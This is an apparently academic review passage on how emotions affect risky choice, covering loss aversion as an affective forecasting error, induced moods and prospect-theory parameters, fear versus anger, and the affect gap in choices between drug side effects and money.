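People choose before they know the outcome, so a wrong prediction of how a loss will feel can affect a choice as much as a correct one. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, argue that loss aversion comes from such mistakes. They gave 51 students $5 each, then tossed a coin to decide whether they would win another $5 or lose $3. Sixteen of the 21 people in a separate group had refused the same gamble.

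The students expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5. Those who won felt about as happy as they had predicted, but those who lost felt better than predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later. Among the students who also described their thoughts, 63% of those who lost had expected to think about their disappointment, but only 29% did. Most thought about the $2 they still had.

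Kermer's group and Charpentier's group agree that small losses, once they have happened, affect people's feelings no more strongly than equal gains do. This fits a review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018), who report that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to their loss aversion when choosing. However, Kermer and colleagues found that people expected losses to affect their feelings more strongly than gains, which could explain loss aversion without any extra weight on feelings about losses. Charpentier and colleagues found that people expected gains and losses to affect their feelings equally.

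Practice might explain the disagreement. Kermer's students predicted their reaction to a single toss, while Charpentier's participants won and lost small sums dozens of times. Kermer and colleagues suggest that repeated losses over a short period might teach people that losing hurts less than they expect. But even if practice corrected the expectations of Charpentier's participants, their choices were still loss averse.

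Outside the laboratory, losses do seem to affect feelings more than gains do. In *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion*, Boyce, Wood and colleagues (2013) used surveys of 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in the United Kingdom, and found that a fall in income affected well-being more than an equivalent rise. They conclude that loss aversion is more than an error in forecasting feelings.

Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, found a larger asymmetry for losses that had not yet happened. They followed 13,969 people in Britain over up to 17 yearly surveys, using a 36-point measure of well-being:

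| Financial situation | Change in well-being |
|---|---|
| Better off than a year ago | +0.52 |
| Worse off than a year ago | −1.06 |
| Expects to be better off next year | +0.09 |
| Expects to be worse off next year | −0.58 |

Past losses affected well-being about twice as much as past gains, and expected losses about six times as much as expected gains. The surveys asked only whether people were better or worse off, not by how much, so these ratios are not direct estimates of λ. Some people may say they are worse off only after a large loss. The more strongly people reacted to expected losses relative to expected gains, the less willing they said they were to take risks, but the link was weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in this asymmetry went with a drop of 0.13 in reported willingness on a 10-point scale.

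### Later studies of feelings and choice

In *How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?*, Grimani, Yemiscigil and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with larger sums and two samples of American adults. In one sample, 311 people chose between imaginary amounts of up to $400. In the other, 268 people chose between real amounts of up to $40. When an amount was certain, expected feelings changed about as much with the size of a gain as with the size of a loss. For gambles with real money, each extra $10 changed the expected feeling by 0.28 points for a loss and 0.09 points for a gain, on a scale from −4 to 4.

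The result for gambles conflicts with the symmetry that Charpentier and colleagues found. Grimani and colleagues suggest that the higher payments might explain the difference, or that people were reacting to risk rather than to loss itself, since the asymmetry disappeared when the amount was certain. None of their gambles combined a gain with a loss, so they could not test whether feelings about losses get more weight in mixed gambles.

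The weights on feelings may also vary from task to task. In *Time matters* (Jäger and Rüsseler, 2025), students rated how they felt about a symbol before deciding whether to gamble on it, how they would feel after the result, and how they would feel about their final score. All three ratings predicted their choices. Feelings about the immediate result had more weight when students had to accept losses to do well overall, and feelings about the final score had more weight when they had to pass up gains.

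In a study of borrowing, expected outcomes predicted people's intentions better than feelings did. Rustam, Sianipar and Takwin (2026), in *An Investigation on Integral Emotions as Parallel Predictors for Risky Financial Behavior*, showed 640 Indonesians short videos about buying a phone on credit and taking out an online loan to expand a café. People rated how harmful or beneficial borrowing would be, how they felt about it now, how they expected to feel later, and how likely they were to do it. Both kinds of feeling predicted the intention to borrow, but the direct link from expected outcome to intention was stronger (0.34 for the phone and 0.25 for the loan) than the link through feelings (0.08 and 0.14).

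This contradicts Charpentier and colleagues less directly than it might seem to. A rating from "very harmful" to "very beneficial" is an evaluation and, unlike an amount in pounds, may reflect how much a person likes the idea of borrowing. The participants also reported intentions instead of making choices, and the researchers measured everything in one survey, so they could not establish whether the feelings came before the intention.

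## How emotional states change risky choices

Charpentier and colleagues linked people's feelings about wins and losses to their choices, but did not try to change how anyone felt. Other researchers have put people in an emotional state, or asked them how they felt as they gambled, and then estimated prospect theory's parameters from their choices. If feelings change the value function, λ or the exponent α should change when the feelings do. Most of the feelings in these studies are incidental.

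### Fearful faces and loss aversion

In *Fear-induced increases in loss aversion are linked to increased neural negative-value coding*, Schulreich, Gerhardt and colleagues (2020) showed 27 people a fearful or neutral face for a quarter of a second before each gamble. Every gamble offered even chances of a gain and a loss, each between €6 and €20, and people could accept or refuse it. They saw all 64 combinations of gain and loss after both kinds of face.

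The average λ was 1.43 after neutral faces and 1.46 after fearful ones (p = 0.024). The researchers used a straight-line value function, so these figures mean that people needed a possible gain of €14.30 to risk losing €10 after a neutral face and €14.60 after a fearful one. They accepted 31.8% of gambles after neutral faces and 30.8% after fearful ones, a difference of less than one gamble in 64. The fearful faces raised the weight of losses relative to gains by about 2%, compared with 43% for disliking a company in the earlier illustration with two multipliers.

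The same group had found in 2016 that loss aversion increased after participants were shown fearful faces, so the direction of the effect has some support. It is less certain that the change was in loss aversion (λ). All the gambles mixed a gain with a loss, so a general reluctance to gamble would also have looked like loss aversion. Schulreich and colleagues acknowledge that gambles with only gains or only losses would help to separate the two.

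The participants made their choices in a brain scanner. After neutral faces, activity in regions including the amygdala, which is involved in fear, tended to fall more with the size of the possible loss in people who were more loss-averse. After fearful faces, activity in parts of the amygdala rose with the size of the loss, and people with a larger increase in this response also had a larger increase in λ. The researchers conclude that fear introduces a different way of valuing losses rather than simply strengthening the usual one. However, the amygdala's response to gains also changed, so it is unclear from the scans whether fear made losses matter more or gains matter less. The link to λ is also a correlation across only 27 people, whose loss aversion barely changed on average.

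Stronger threats have not had the same effect. Schulreich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the threat of an electric shock left loss aversion unchanged, and *Anxiety promotes memory for mood-congruent faces but does not alter loss aversion* reports the same result. This is surprising if fear raises λ, since a shock is more frightening than a photograph. Perhaps a face causes brief fear, while a continuing threat causes anxiety. *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety* fits this idea. It used gambles designed to separate risk aversion from loss aversion, and found that people with anxiety disorders were more risk-averse than healthy people but no more loss-averse.

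Fear may not be the relevant emotion. In *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, happy and fearful faces both increased loss aversion, though only in the less anxious half of the participants (14 people).

### Relief from the threat of a shock

In *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking*, van Well, O'Doherty and van Winden (2019) taught 30 students to associate one abstract image with an uncomfortable electric shock and another with a light touch on the wrist. The students then made 168 choices between a sure €10 and a chance of a larger prize, from €11 to €93, while one of the images was on the screen. A shock or touch followed on 30% of trials, whatever the student chose.

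The 28 students in the analysis took the sure €10 equally often with both images (p = 0.953). The researchers then separated choices made just after a shock, just after a touch and after neither, because a recent reminder might strengthen the association. Just after a touch, α was 0.755 when students saw the touch image and 0.700 when they saw the shock image. In the remaining trials it was 0.679. The researchers attribute the highest figure to relief. Someone who takes the odds at face value would need an even chance of winning about €28 (α = 0.679), €27 (α = 0.700) or €25 (α = 0.755) to match a sure €10.

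The evidence for this is weak. The difference between 0.755 and 0.700 had a p-value of 0.028 on a one-tailed test, which is about 0.06 on a two-tailed test. The comparison with the remaining trials was stronger (p = 0.002, one-tailed), but van Well and colleagues had not expected the effect to depend on a reminder, and they tested for this only after the main comparison showed no effect. They advise caution for similar reasons.

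The researchers found a straighter value function, which makes a large prize worth more relative to a small one. If the effect is real, it differs from the multipliers on gains and losses. Multiplying the value of every prize by the same amount would only make choices slightly more consistent. If relief added the same pleasant feeling to both options, the additions would cancel out and the choice would not change. The experiment involved no losses, so it could not measure λ.

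### Feelings tracked during a series of gambles

In *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making*, Asutay and Västfjäll (2022) measured feelings instead of inducing them. In an online experiment, 101 people each accepted or refused 50 gambles with four possible outcomes. After each result, they rated how pleasant and how activated they felt. The researchers tested whether these ratings predicted λ, the exponent and the consistency of the next choice.

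When people felt more aroused than usual, they were slightly more averse to losses and risks, and they chose more consistently. How pleasant they felt had no reliable effect on any of the model's parameters. A rise of one standard deviation in arousal went with an increase of 0.01 to 0.07 in loss aversion (λ) and a fall of 0.04 to 0.13 in the exponent of the value function (95% intervals). At the midpoint of each interval, the gain needed to make up for an even chance of losing 50 rises from about 52 to about 57. The starting figure is close to 50 because the group was hardly loss-averse, with an average λ between 0.96 and 1.09.

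The effect of arousal remained after the researchers adjusted for the previous result. How the effect divides between the parameters is less certain. A lower exponent shrinks the value of every gamble, while higher consistency makes people respond more strongly to those reduced values, so the two changes partly offset each other. Fifty choices per person are also few for estimating three parameters and how each varies with feeling.

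Bennett, Fulton and Forbes (2024), in *Chasing emotional losses*, found that pleasantness did matter. They ran two online experiments, with 329 and 524 people, and analysed data from the 829 who passed attention checks. On each trial, people chose between two cards and then saw the results of both. Each card showed the odds of two possible results, which ranged from a loss of 200 points to a gain of 200. Every few trials, people rated their feelings on a slider from "extremely unhappy" to "extremely happy".

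In both experiments, people chose the riskier card more often when they felt worse than usual. In the model, this came mainly from a higher exponent, which meant that large gains kept more of their value. The exponent was also higher in people who felt worse on average. Loss aversion (λ) fell slightly when someone felt worse than usual, according to the results, although one passage in the discussion says mood had no effect on it. For losses, the changes in λ and the exponent roughly cancelled out, so mood mostly affected how people valued gains.

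These effects are reliable but tiny. When someone felt one standard deviation worse than usual, the exponent rose by 0.005. That increases the value of a gain of 200, relative to that of a gain of 100, by only about 0.3%.

### Can both results be right?

The two tracking studies conflict less than they seem to. Asutay and Västfjäll's participants made about 5,000 choices in total, while Bennett and colleagues' participants made about 84,000, so the smaller study could easily have missed such a small effect of pleasantness. Bennett and colleagues also did not measure arousal. In the smaller study, gains and losses both raised arousal, and gains raised it more, so people who felt good were often aroused as well. If the same was true in the card task, some of the caution that Bennett and colleagues link to feeling good may have come from arousal.

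The conflict with the fearful-faces result may come from the kind of bad feeling involved. People who had just lost points were probably disappointed, and a disappointed person can hope to make up for the loss by winning. Bennett and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, based on Isen's idea that happy people avoid gambles to protect their mood. People who feel bad have less to protect, and a large win might cheer them up. A frightened person has no such reason to gamble. But this explanation remains a guess, because a slider from unhappy to happy cannot distinguish disappointment from fear.

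Measuring people's feelings instead of inducing them also makes it harder to rule out other causes of their choices. Bennett and colleagues adjusted for the result of the previous trial, but a longer run of bad results could both make people unhappy and leave them well behind. Someone who is 300 points down may gamble to break even, whatever their mood.

Experiments that used music to induce good moods have found the opposite pattern. In *Risk ON / Risk OFF*, people accepted 54.1% of gambles while listening to their favourite music, 51.4% in silence and 47.4% while listening to music they disliked. The difference between liked and disliked music was greatest, at about 10 percentage points, when the possible gain was around twice the possible loss, as in the finely balanced coin toss that pays 100 or loses 50.

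Bennett and colleagues suggest that timing could explain such differences. A win can repair a bad mood only if people learn about it straight away, and some of the studies in which good moods increased risk-taking gave no immediate feedback. They make the same point about a New York study in which people bought more lottery tickets when the city's mood was better, since buyers wait days for a result. Timing cannot explain why Asutay and Västfjäll found no effect of pleasantness, because their participants saw every result at once. An experiment could test the idea by giving some people immediate results and others delayed results.

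### Fear and anger

Two equally unpleasant feelings can have opposite effects on risk-taking. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people estimated risks pessimistically and made cautious choices, while angry people estimated risks optimistically and made riskier choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

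Lerner and Keltner explain the difference by proposing that each emotion comes with a way of interpreting events, which carries over to unrelated judgements. Fearful people feel unsure what will happen and feel they have little control over it, while angry people feel certain and in control. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* points out that both emotions are unpleasant and intense, so neither valence nor arousal can explain why fear makes people cautious and anger makes them bold.

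Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, ran preregistered replications of three of the four original studies with 780 Americans. They had reason to check the findings because some of the original p-values were between 0.05 and 0.08 even on one-tailed tests. Participants reported how fearful, angry, happy and hopeful they generally were, then estimated their chances of experiencing various life events and responded to the "Asian disease problem". In one version, people choose between saving 200 of 600 patients for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all of them.

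The results supported the theory for people's estimates overall and for positive and ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for choices in the disease problem. The results for hope also did not fit the theory, which predicts that hopeful people will judge ambiguous events much as fearful people do, because both emotions involve uncertainty and little control.

An estimate of one's chances is a belief, so the replication links emotional traits to beliefs about the future. The disease problem states the odds, so in prospect theory a person's choice depends on values and decision weights. In the 2026 model, feeling changes values but not probabilities.

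However, Lu and colleagues left out the original study that induced fear and anger. Temporary emotions may also affect choices even if lasting traits do not. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals*, Chinese students' general levels of fear and anger were unrelated to their choices, but inducing fear made students more cautious and inducing anger made them less cautious. In *Emotions and Risk Attitudes*, Meier (2022) used a large panel survey and also found that the same person's attitude to risk changed along with their happiness, anger and fear.

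*Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* reports an experiment in which the two emotions had opposite effects when options were described as gains, but not when they were described as losses. The researchers infer that fear and anger change risk aversion but not loss aversion (λ). The inference about loss aversion is weak, because λ cannot be separated from choice consistency when every option is a loss.

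Conte, Levati and Nardi (2018), in *Risk Preferences and the Role of Emotions*, found that joviality, sadness, fear and anger all made people less risk-averse, whereas some other experiments find that emotions have opposite effects. Their result contradicts both the theory about certainty and control and the common view that fear makes people cautious.

### Which parameter changes?

| Study | Feeling | People analysed | Change |
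|---|---|---|---|
| Schulreich and colleagues | Fearful faces instead of neutral ones | 27 | λ up by 0.03 |
| van Well and colleagues | Relief from the threat of a shock | 28 | Exponent up by 0.055 |
| Asutay and Västfjäll | One standard deviation more aroused | 101 | λ up by about 0.04, exponent down by about 0.09, choices more consistent |
| Bennett and colleagues | One standard deviation happier than usual | 829 | λ up by 0.02, exponent down by 0.005 |

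A study can find changes only in parameters its model allows to vary. Schulreich and colleagues fixed the exponent at 1, so any change in curvature would have appeared as a change in λ or in how noisy the choices were. The two tracking studies assumed that people take probabilities at face value, so a change in probability weighting would have appeared in other parameters.

Probability weighting may well change with feeling. Schulreich, Heussen and colleagues (2014), in *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices*, used music to make people happier. Schulreich (2017) summarises the result in a doctoral thesis: happier people gave more weight to their chances of winning. The relevant parameter raises or lowers the whole weighting curve, which the 1992 formula cannot do on its own. Van Well and colleagues used a curve that can:

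w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If γ is 1, raising δ from 1 to 1.2 increases the weight on an even chance from 0.50 to about 0.55. That makes a gamble on a gain more attractive, as a higher α does. Their effects can be separated in principle because α matters only when the prizes differ in size, while δ matters even when they are the same. In the relief experiment, letting α vary gave the best fit, and the researchers found no clear effect on δ or γ. Happiness and relief might act on different parameters, or they might have similar effects that the studies attributed to different parameters because their samples were small.

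Of the parameters in the table, the exponent has the broader evidence for an effect of feeling. It changed with feeling in all three studies that estimated it, and the study of anxiety disorders also found a difference in risk aversion but not in loss aversion. The changes in λ are small, and no change appeared under the threat of a shock. The exponent rose with relief but fell with happiness, so the direction of its change does not depend simply on whether a feeling is good or bad.

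Arousal explains more of the pattern. Relief is a calm feeling, while wins and emotional faces are arousing, so caution might increase with arousal whether the feeling is good or bad. That would explain why happy faces, like fearful ones, raised loss aversion. It would not explain why angry people take more risks. Nor would it explain why students chose the same way whether they saw the image they associated with shocks or the other image, even though their pupils widened more at the shock image, a sign of arousal.

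### Moods and feelings about the object

Neither change found in the value function would produce the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit. A higher λ affects only perceived risk, while a higher exponent raises both perceived risk and perceived benefit for gains and losses above one unit of money. If the change in exponent from 0.700 to 0.755 applied to losses as well, the value of a gain of 100 would rise by 29% and the impact of a loss of 50 by 24%. Relief would then make the same investment seem both more beneficial and riskier.

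This is at most weak evidence against affective valuation, because the feelings in these experiments were not about the outcomes at stake. The affect heuristic concerns how someone feels about the thing being judged, such as a reactor or a company, and a €20 win after a photograph of a stranger's face gives people little to like or dislike. A mood can act like a feeling about an object if people mistake one for the other, and in Efendic and colleagues' replication, pleasant moods were associated with a slightly stronger inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit. Jäger and Rüsseler go further and treat a person's current feeling as a summary of everything they feel, whether or not it concerns the decision. Even so, a mood is present while a person considers every option, whereas liking one company and not another would favour the first company's gains.

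## Choices with emotionally charged outcomes

Upsetting or delightful outcomes evoke integral feelings, meaning feelings about the outcome itself, and several studies suggest that these feelings change how people respond to probabilities. Psychologists use "affect-rich" for outcomes that evoke strong feeling, such as medical side effects, and "affect-poor" for those that evoke little, such as small sums of money. The labels are relative, since people also get upset about losing money.

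An effect on probabilities would be a problem for the 2026 model, in which feeling changes the values of outcomes but not their decision weights.

### A kiss or $50

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that the probability weighting curve is more S-shaped for affect-rich outcomes. If so, going from no chance to a small chance, or from a large chance to certainty, should matter more than it does with money, and changes in between should matter less.

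In one experiment, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When both prizes were certain, 35% chose the kiss, compared with 70% when each prize had a 1% chance.

Standard prospect theory cannot explain this switch. It gives both 1% chances the same decision weight, so anyone who prefers a certain $50 to a certain kiss should also prefer the 1% chance of $50. Multiplying the value of the kiss cannot explain the switch either, because it makes the kiss more attractive in both cases. A weighting curve that depends on the outcome can. In the two-parameter curve that van Well and colleagues used, with δ at 1, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.06 if γ is 0.6 and 0.20 if γ is 0.3. If γ is 0.6 for the money and 0.3 for the kiss, a person would prefer the chance of a kiss even if a certain kiss were worth only a third as much to them as $50.

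A much larger study, *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), gave 7,218 people the choice and did not replicate the result. The kiss was chosen by 51% when the prizes were certain and 47% when they were unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original (p = 0.002). The original estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% interval for the effect size from almost zero to 1.74. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists no other replication in its online atlas.

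### Side effects and their price in money

Evidence from unpleasant outcomes has held up better. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students in Basel to imagine an illness that two drugs treated equally well. One drug always caused a particular side effect and the other caused none. For each of 12 side effects, the students stated how much extra they would pay to avoid it. The median extra payment ranged from 10 Swiss francs for fatigue, fever or diarrhoea to 50 for memory loss.

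The researchers used these prices to match each choice between drugs with a choice between losses of money. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. She would choose between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of insomnia, and separately between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. If the prices reflect how bad she thinks the side effects are, she should choose the same way both times.

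On average, the students switched in 46.4% of the pairs. Pachur and colleagues call this difference between the two kinds of choice the affect gap. They also found it with pleasant outcomes, in a study where people could win hotel extras such as a sea view or a massage.

| Outcomes | People | Choices that switched | Ignored probability with money | Ignored probability with affect-rich outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
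| Side effects | 40 | 46.4% | 5% | 45% |
| Hotel extras | 80 | 36.7% | 4% | 39% |
| Side effects, second study | 96 | 42.6% | 21% | 76% |

The last two columns give the share of people whose choices best fitted a rule that ignores probability. For side effects, the rule was minimax, which picks the drug with the less severe side effect however likely it is. The researchers compared it with choosing by expected value.

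The switching rates alone are weak evidence, because people also change their minds when they face the same choice twice, and two unrelated answers would differ half the time. The direction of the switches is more informative. In both studies of side effects, when a student switched and expected value and minimax favored different options, the student followed expected value for money and minimax for drugs in 86% of cases. Random switching would have produced this pattern in about half of cases.

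In the second study of side effects, participants clicked boxes on a screen to reveal the outcomes and their probabilities. In choices about money, they opened outcomes and probabilities equally often, about 5.5 times each per choice. In choices about side effects, they opened outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times. Pachur and colleagues take this as further evidence that people neglect probability when outcomes are affect-rich. But each choice had only four probability boxes, so participants still opened them about as often as they needed to, and any neglect of probability mostly came after they had seen it.

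### Distorted weights or ignored odds

A person who ignores probability can look like a person with a very distorted weighting curve. As γ falls, the curve flattens, and when γ is near zero, almost every probability gets the same weight. Prospect theory then makes nearly the same predictions as minimax. When Pachur and colleagues fitted both models to the pooled drug choices, the models performed about equally well, and the estimate of γ was 0.001.

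When advising patients, a doctor might draw attention away from small chances if people exaggerate them, but should make the odds more prominent if people ignore them altogether.

The pleasant outcomes did not show the same distortion. In the study of hotel extras, γ was nearly the same for money (0.60) and for the extras (0.62). This fits the failed retest of the kiss experiment, though more people seemed to ignore probability when they chose between extras.

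Two later studies collected enough choices per person to estimate separate weighting curves for each individual. In *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of 23 people in Oslo as they made 84 choices between drugs and 84 between matched sums of money. In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) had 82 students make 44 choices of each kind. For half of the students, the researchers printed the student's own price beside each side effect. This addressed the objection by the psychologist Peter McGraw and colleagues that people may struggle to combine a probability with an outcome described only in words.

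| Group | γ, money | γ, side effects | δ, money | δ, side effects | Exponent, money | Exponent, side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-imaging study | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 2.47 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Students, prices not shown | 0.49 | 0.34 | 1.72 | 5.58 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Students, prices shown | 0.49 | 0.35 | 2.06 | 4.45 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

When the outcomes were side effects, people in all three groups responded less to differences in probability (a lower γ) and gave the possible harm more weight overall (a higher δ). Printing the prices made no clear difference to these parameters or to how often people switched, so the lack of numbers does not seem to explain the gap.

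The exponent of the value function also rose, but the increase was clear only among students who saw the prices. A higher exponent means that differences in price mattered more. These choices do not directly test Hsee and Rottenstreich's later proposal that people who value by feeling respond less to quantity, which might seem to predict a lower exponent, because depression is a different experience from insomnia, not a larger amount of it.

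In the brain scans, the amygdala was more active during choices between side effects. The supramarginal gyrus, a region that earlier studies link to mental calculation, was more active during choices between sums of money, and its activity varied with the decision weights. The researchers conclude that people calculate more when the outcomes are money and rely more on emotion and personal memories when they are side effects. Part of the difference may arise because a sum of money gives people an extra number to process.

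Neither study found that everyone neglects probability. Only six of the 23 people in the scanner had a γ of 0.15 or less for side effects. Among the students who saw no prices, prospect theory best described the choices of 95% for money but only 29% for side effects. Minimax best described the side-effect choices of another 31%, and neither model did better than random guessing for the remaining 40%. The difference between choices about money and choices about side effects is therefore clearer than the decision process that produces it.

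Suter and colleagues also applied Mukherjee's dual-system model to the students' choices. As Mukherjee had predicted, the weight on the affective system rose, from 0.20 for money to 0.44 for side effects. But the model did not describe the choices better than prospect theory and minimax, and it left as many people's choices unexplained.

Side effects and money differ in more than affect, so the researchers also compared outcomes within each category. For money, γ was 0.42 when both losses had low affect ratings and 0.23 when both had high ones. For side effects, the values were 0.29 and 0.22. These comparisons are better evidence that affect lowers γ, but the more upsetting monetary losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15. People may pay less attention to the odds when more is at stake, regardless of how they feel.

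### Time pressure and age

Strong feelings might leave people with less capacity to combine odds and outcomes. Philips, Pachur and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* that, if so, time pressure should widen the affect gap. They told 80 students to choose as fast as possible and 73 others to take their time. The hurried students took a median of 3.0 seconds per choice, and the others took 4.8 seconds.

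Hurrying barely changed how the students chose between drugs. About 61% of both the hurried and unhurried groups followed a rule of picking the drug with the less upsetting side effect, whatever its probability. Philips and colleagues call this rule the affect heuristic, but it is much narrower than using feeling to judge risks and benefits. When the choices involved money, 81% of the hurried students and 89% of the others followed expected value. The difference in risk aversion between drug and money choices even shrank slightly under time pressure.

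This counts against the idea that people ignore odds because they are overloaded, and against the willpower model, which predicts that people under strain will follow their feelings more. But the pressure was mild, and the hurried students did not report significantly more stress. Philips and colleagues suggest that people may instead be trying to avoid regret. A patient who became depressed after choosing the drug that could cause depression might find little comfort in having had the better odds.

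In *The affect gap in risky choice is similar for younger and older adults*, Frank and Pachur (2025) compared 100 people aged 18 to 29 with 100 aged 65 to 80. When the outcomes were side effects rather than money, both groups were more risk-averse, chose the option with the better expected value less often, and tended to give probability less weight. Only the younger adults were more sensitive to differences between side effects than to differences between sums of money. The change in probability weighting therefore appears more general than the change in the value function.

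Philips notes in a doctoral thesis that other researchers have found the gap when people choose for someone else and when they learn the odds from experience. A weakness of this research, Philips points out, is that it has inferred people's feelings from ratings they gave after choosing. Someone who has just avoided a drug because it might cause depression may rate depression as more upsetting to justify the choice.

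### Putting affect ratings into the equation

Comparing side effects with money treats affect as either high or low. Fulawka and Pachur (2022), in *An Affective Probability Weighting Function for Risky Choice with Nonmonetary Outcomes*, let it vary by degrees. Their model uses a person's rating of how upsetting each outcome would be, a, in three places:

v(x) = a

γₓ = γ^(|a| / max|a|)

δₓ = δ · |a|

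The rating replaces the monetary value of the outcome and is negative for an unpleasant one. The term max|a| is the top of the rating scale, here 10. Then γₓ and δₓ replace γ and δ in the two-parameter weighting curve.

More upsetting outcomes have a flatter and higher curve. For example, if γ is 0.4, γₓ is 0.83 for an outcome rated 2 and 0.4 for one rated 10. The model has only one γ and one δ to estimate for each person, so the added flexibility comes from the ratings.

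Fulawka and Pachur tested the two changes to the weighting curve separately and together. In two published data sets of 80 people each, participants chose between drugs with one possible side effect. In a third set, 92 people chose between drugs with two possible side effects, in two sessions at least two weeks apart. The version with both changes predicted choices best in every case except one of the published sets, where changing γ alone did about as well.

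The results differed between simple and complicated choices. In one published data set, the probability-weighting curve was almost straight for the mildest side effects and almost flat for the worst. When each drug had two side effects, each with a chance below 10%, the curve was almost flat for all side effects, and affect mainly changed its height.

Every version in this comparison used affect ratings as values, so the comparison tested affective weighting but not affective valuation. *Beyond Lotteries*, a later preprint on the same framework, tests both. In four datasets with 240 people in total, these two changes improved predictions for nonmonetary choices but not for monetary ones. Pachur had earlier presented a version with a third change, in which people value each outcome relative to the worst one in the problem, but the preprint does not propose it.

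The failure with money seems to conflict with Charpentier and colleagues' finding that reported feelings predict gambles better than the amounts do. The difference may be due to precision, since they fitted a smooth curve to well over a hundred ratings per person, whereas a single rating from 1 to 10 may not distinguish a loss of 20 francs from one of 25. For insomnia and depression there is no exact amount to lose, so a rating may be the best measure available.

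*Beyond Lotteries* also reports an eye-tracking study of 68 people choosing between nonmonetary options. The more upsetting the worst outcome in a problem was, the more risk-averse people were and the less attention they paid to the probabilities. This comparison does not involve money, so it avoids the objection that people process sums of money and side effects differently. It still does not show whether feeling or something else about severe outcomes draws attention away from the probabilities.

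### Choosing between two drugs

One example choice in the brain-imaging study is between a drug with a 15% chance of insomnia and a drug with a 5% chance of depression. In Pachur and colleagues' first study, people rated insomnia at about 6 out of 10 and depression at 8.75, and would pay a median of 20 francs to avoid insomnia and 35 francs to avoid depression.

The calculation below uses these ratings with invented weighting parameters. The fixed curve has a γ of 0.5 and a δ of 1. Affective weighting starts from a γ of 0.4 and a δ of 0.14, which give the two side effects an average γₓ of about 0.5 and an average δₓ of about 1. Average sensitivity to probability is therefore about the same in both versions and does not explain the difference between them.

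| Method | 15% chance of insomnia | 5% chance of depression | Preferred drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price × probability | −3.00 | −1.75 | Risk of depression |
| Affect rating × probability | −0.90 | −0.44 | Risk of depression |
| Affect rating × fixed weight | −1.77 | −1.63 | Risk of depression |
| Affect rating × affective weight | −1.42 | −2.16 | Risk of insomnia |
| Minimax | −6.00 | −8.75 | Risk of insomnia |

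With the fixed curve, insomnia has a weight of 0.30 and depression 0.19, so the person still prefers the drug that might cause depression because depression is less likely. With affective weighting, insomnia has a weight of 0.24 and depression 0.25. Depression is a third as likely as insomnia but counts slightly more, so the person chooses the drug that might cause insomnia. Someone using minimax would make the same choice, but a person using affective weighting still takes some account of probability.

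### What a change in values alone would miss

A model that changes only values could also explain this one choice. With the fixed curve, raising the value of depression by about 9% is enough to reverse the preference. To tell the models apart, researchers have to vary the probabilities. Under the fixed curve, raising the probability of a side effect from 5% to 50% multiplies its weight by 2.7 for both insomnia and depression, however bad the person thinks they are. With affective weighting, the same increase multiplies insomnia's weight by 3.4 and depression's by only 2.2.

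The lower γ for side effects, the reduced attention to probabilities and the better predictions from affective weighting are all evidence of the second kind of response. A simple change in values would have trouble explaining the affect gap. If every side effect felt 1.4 times as bad as losing its price, both drugs would become worse by the same proportion and nobody would have a reason to switch. For values to explain the gap, the prices would have to understate some side effects more than others. In Pachur and colleagues' first study, people rated each side effect as 1.3 to 1.5 times as upsetting as paying its price, and the ratio was no higher for the most severe ones. Ratios of ratings are a crude measure, but these give little support to an explanation based only on values.

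The higher δ is more ambiguous, because it could equally reflect a change in value instead of the change in weighting that Fulawka and Pachur describe. Where the weighting curve is flat, the weight of a side effect depends on its affect rating and not on its probability. Multiplying this weight by the value gives a number that depends only on the rating, and a steeper value function would give the same number. The choices between drugs with two side effects come close to this case.

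Asking patients separately about severity and probability would not show how they weigh probabilities when choosing. A patient can correctly say that depression is a third as likely as insomnia but still give the two chances equal weight in the choice. Because the 2026 model has fixed weighting parameters, it would attribute such a choice to how bad the patient thinks depression is, and so overestimate how much a lower chance of depression would reassure the patient.

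Affective weighting alone does not produce the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, because it depends on feelings about particular outcomes. Someone who dreads a reactor accident may feel nothing in particular about the electricity. For the relationship to appear, liking the reactor would have to make the accident less upsetting and the electricity more appealing, as in the illustration with two multipliers. Affective weighting could then magnify the effect. In the drug example, lowering the rating of depression by 20%, from 8.75 to 7, reduces depression's contribution to the total by 44%, because both its value and its weight fall.

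## Explanations that leave feeling out

Someone can decide that nuclear power is dangerous and not very useful without feeling much about it. A purely cognitive account explains such judgements with beliefs, memory, attention and probabilities, and has no variable for feeling. Such accounts exist for ratings of risk and benefit, for loss aversion and for probability weighting, but none covers all three.

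### Remembered deaths and dread

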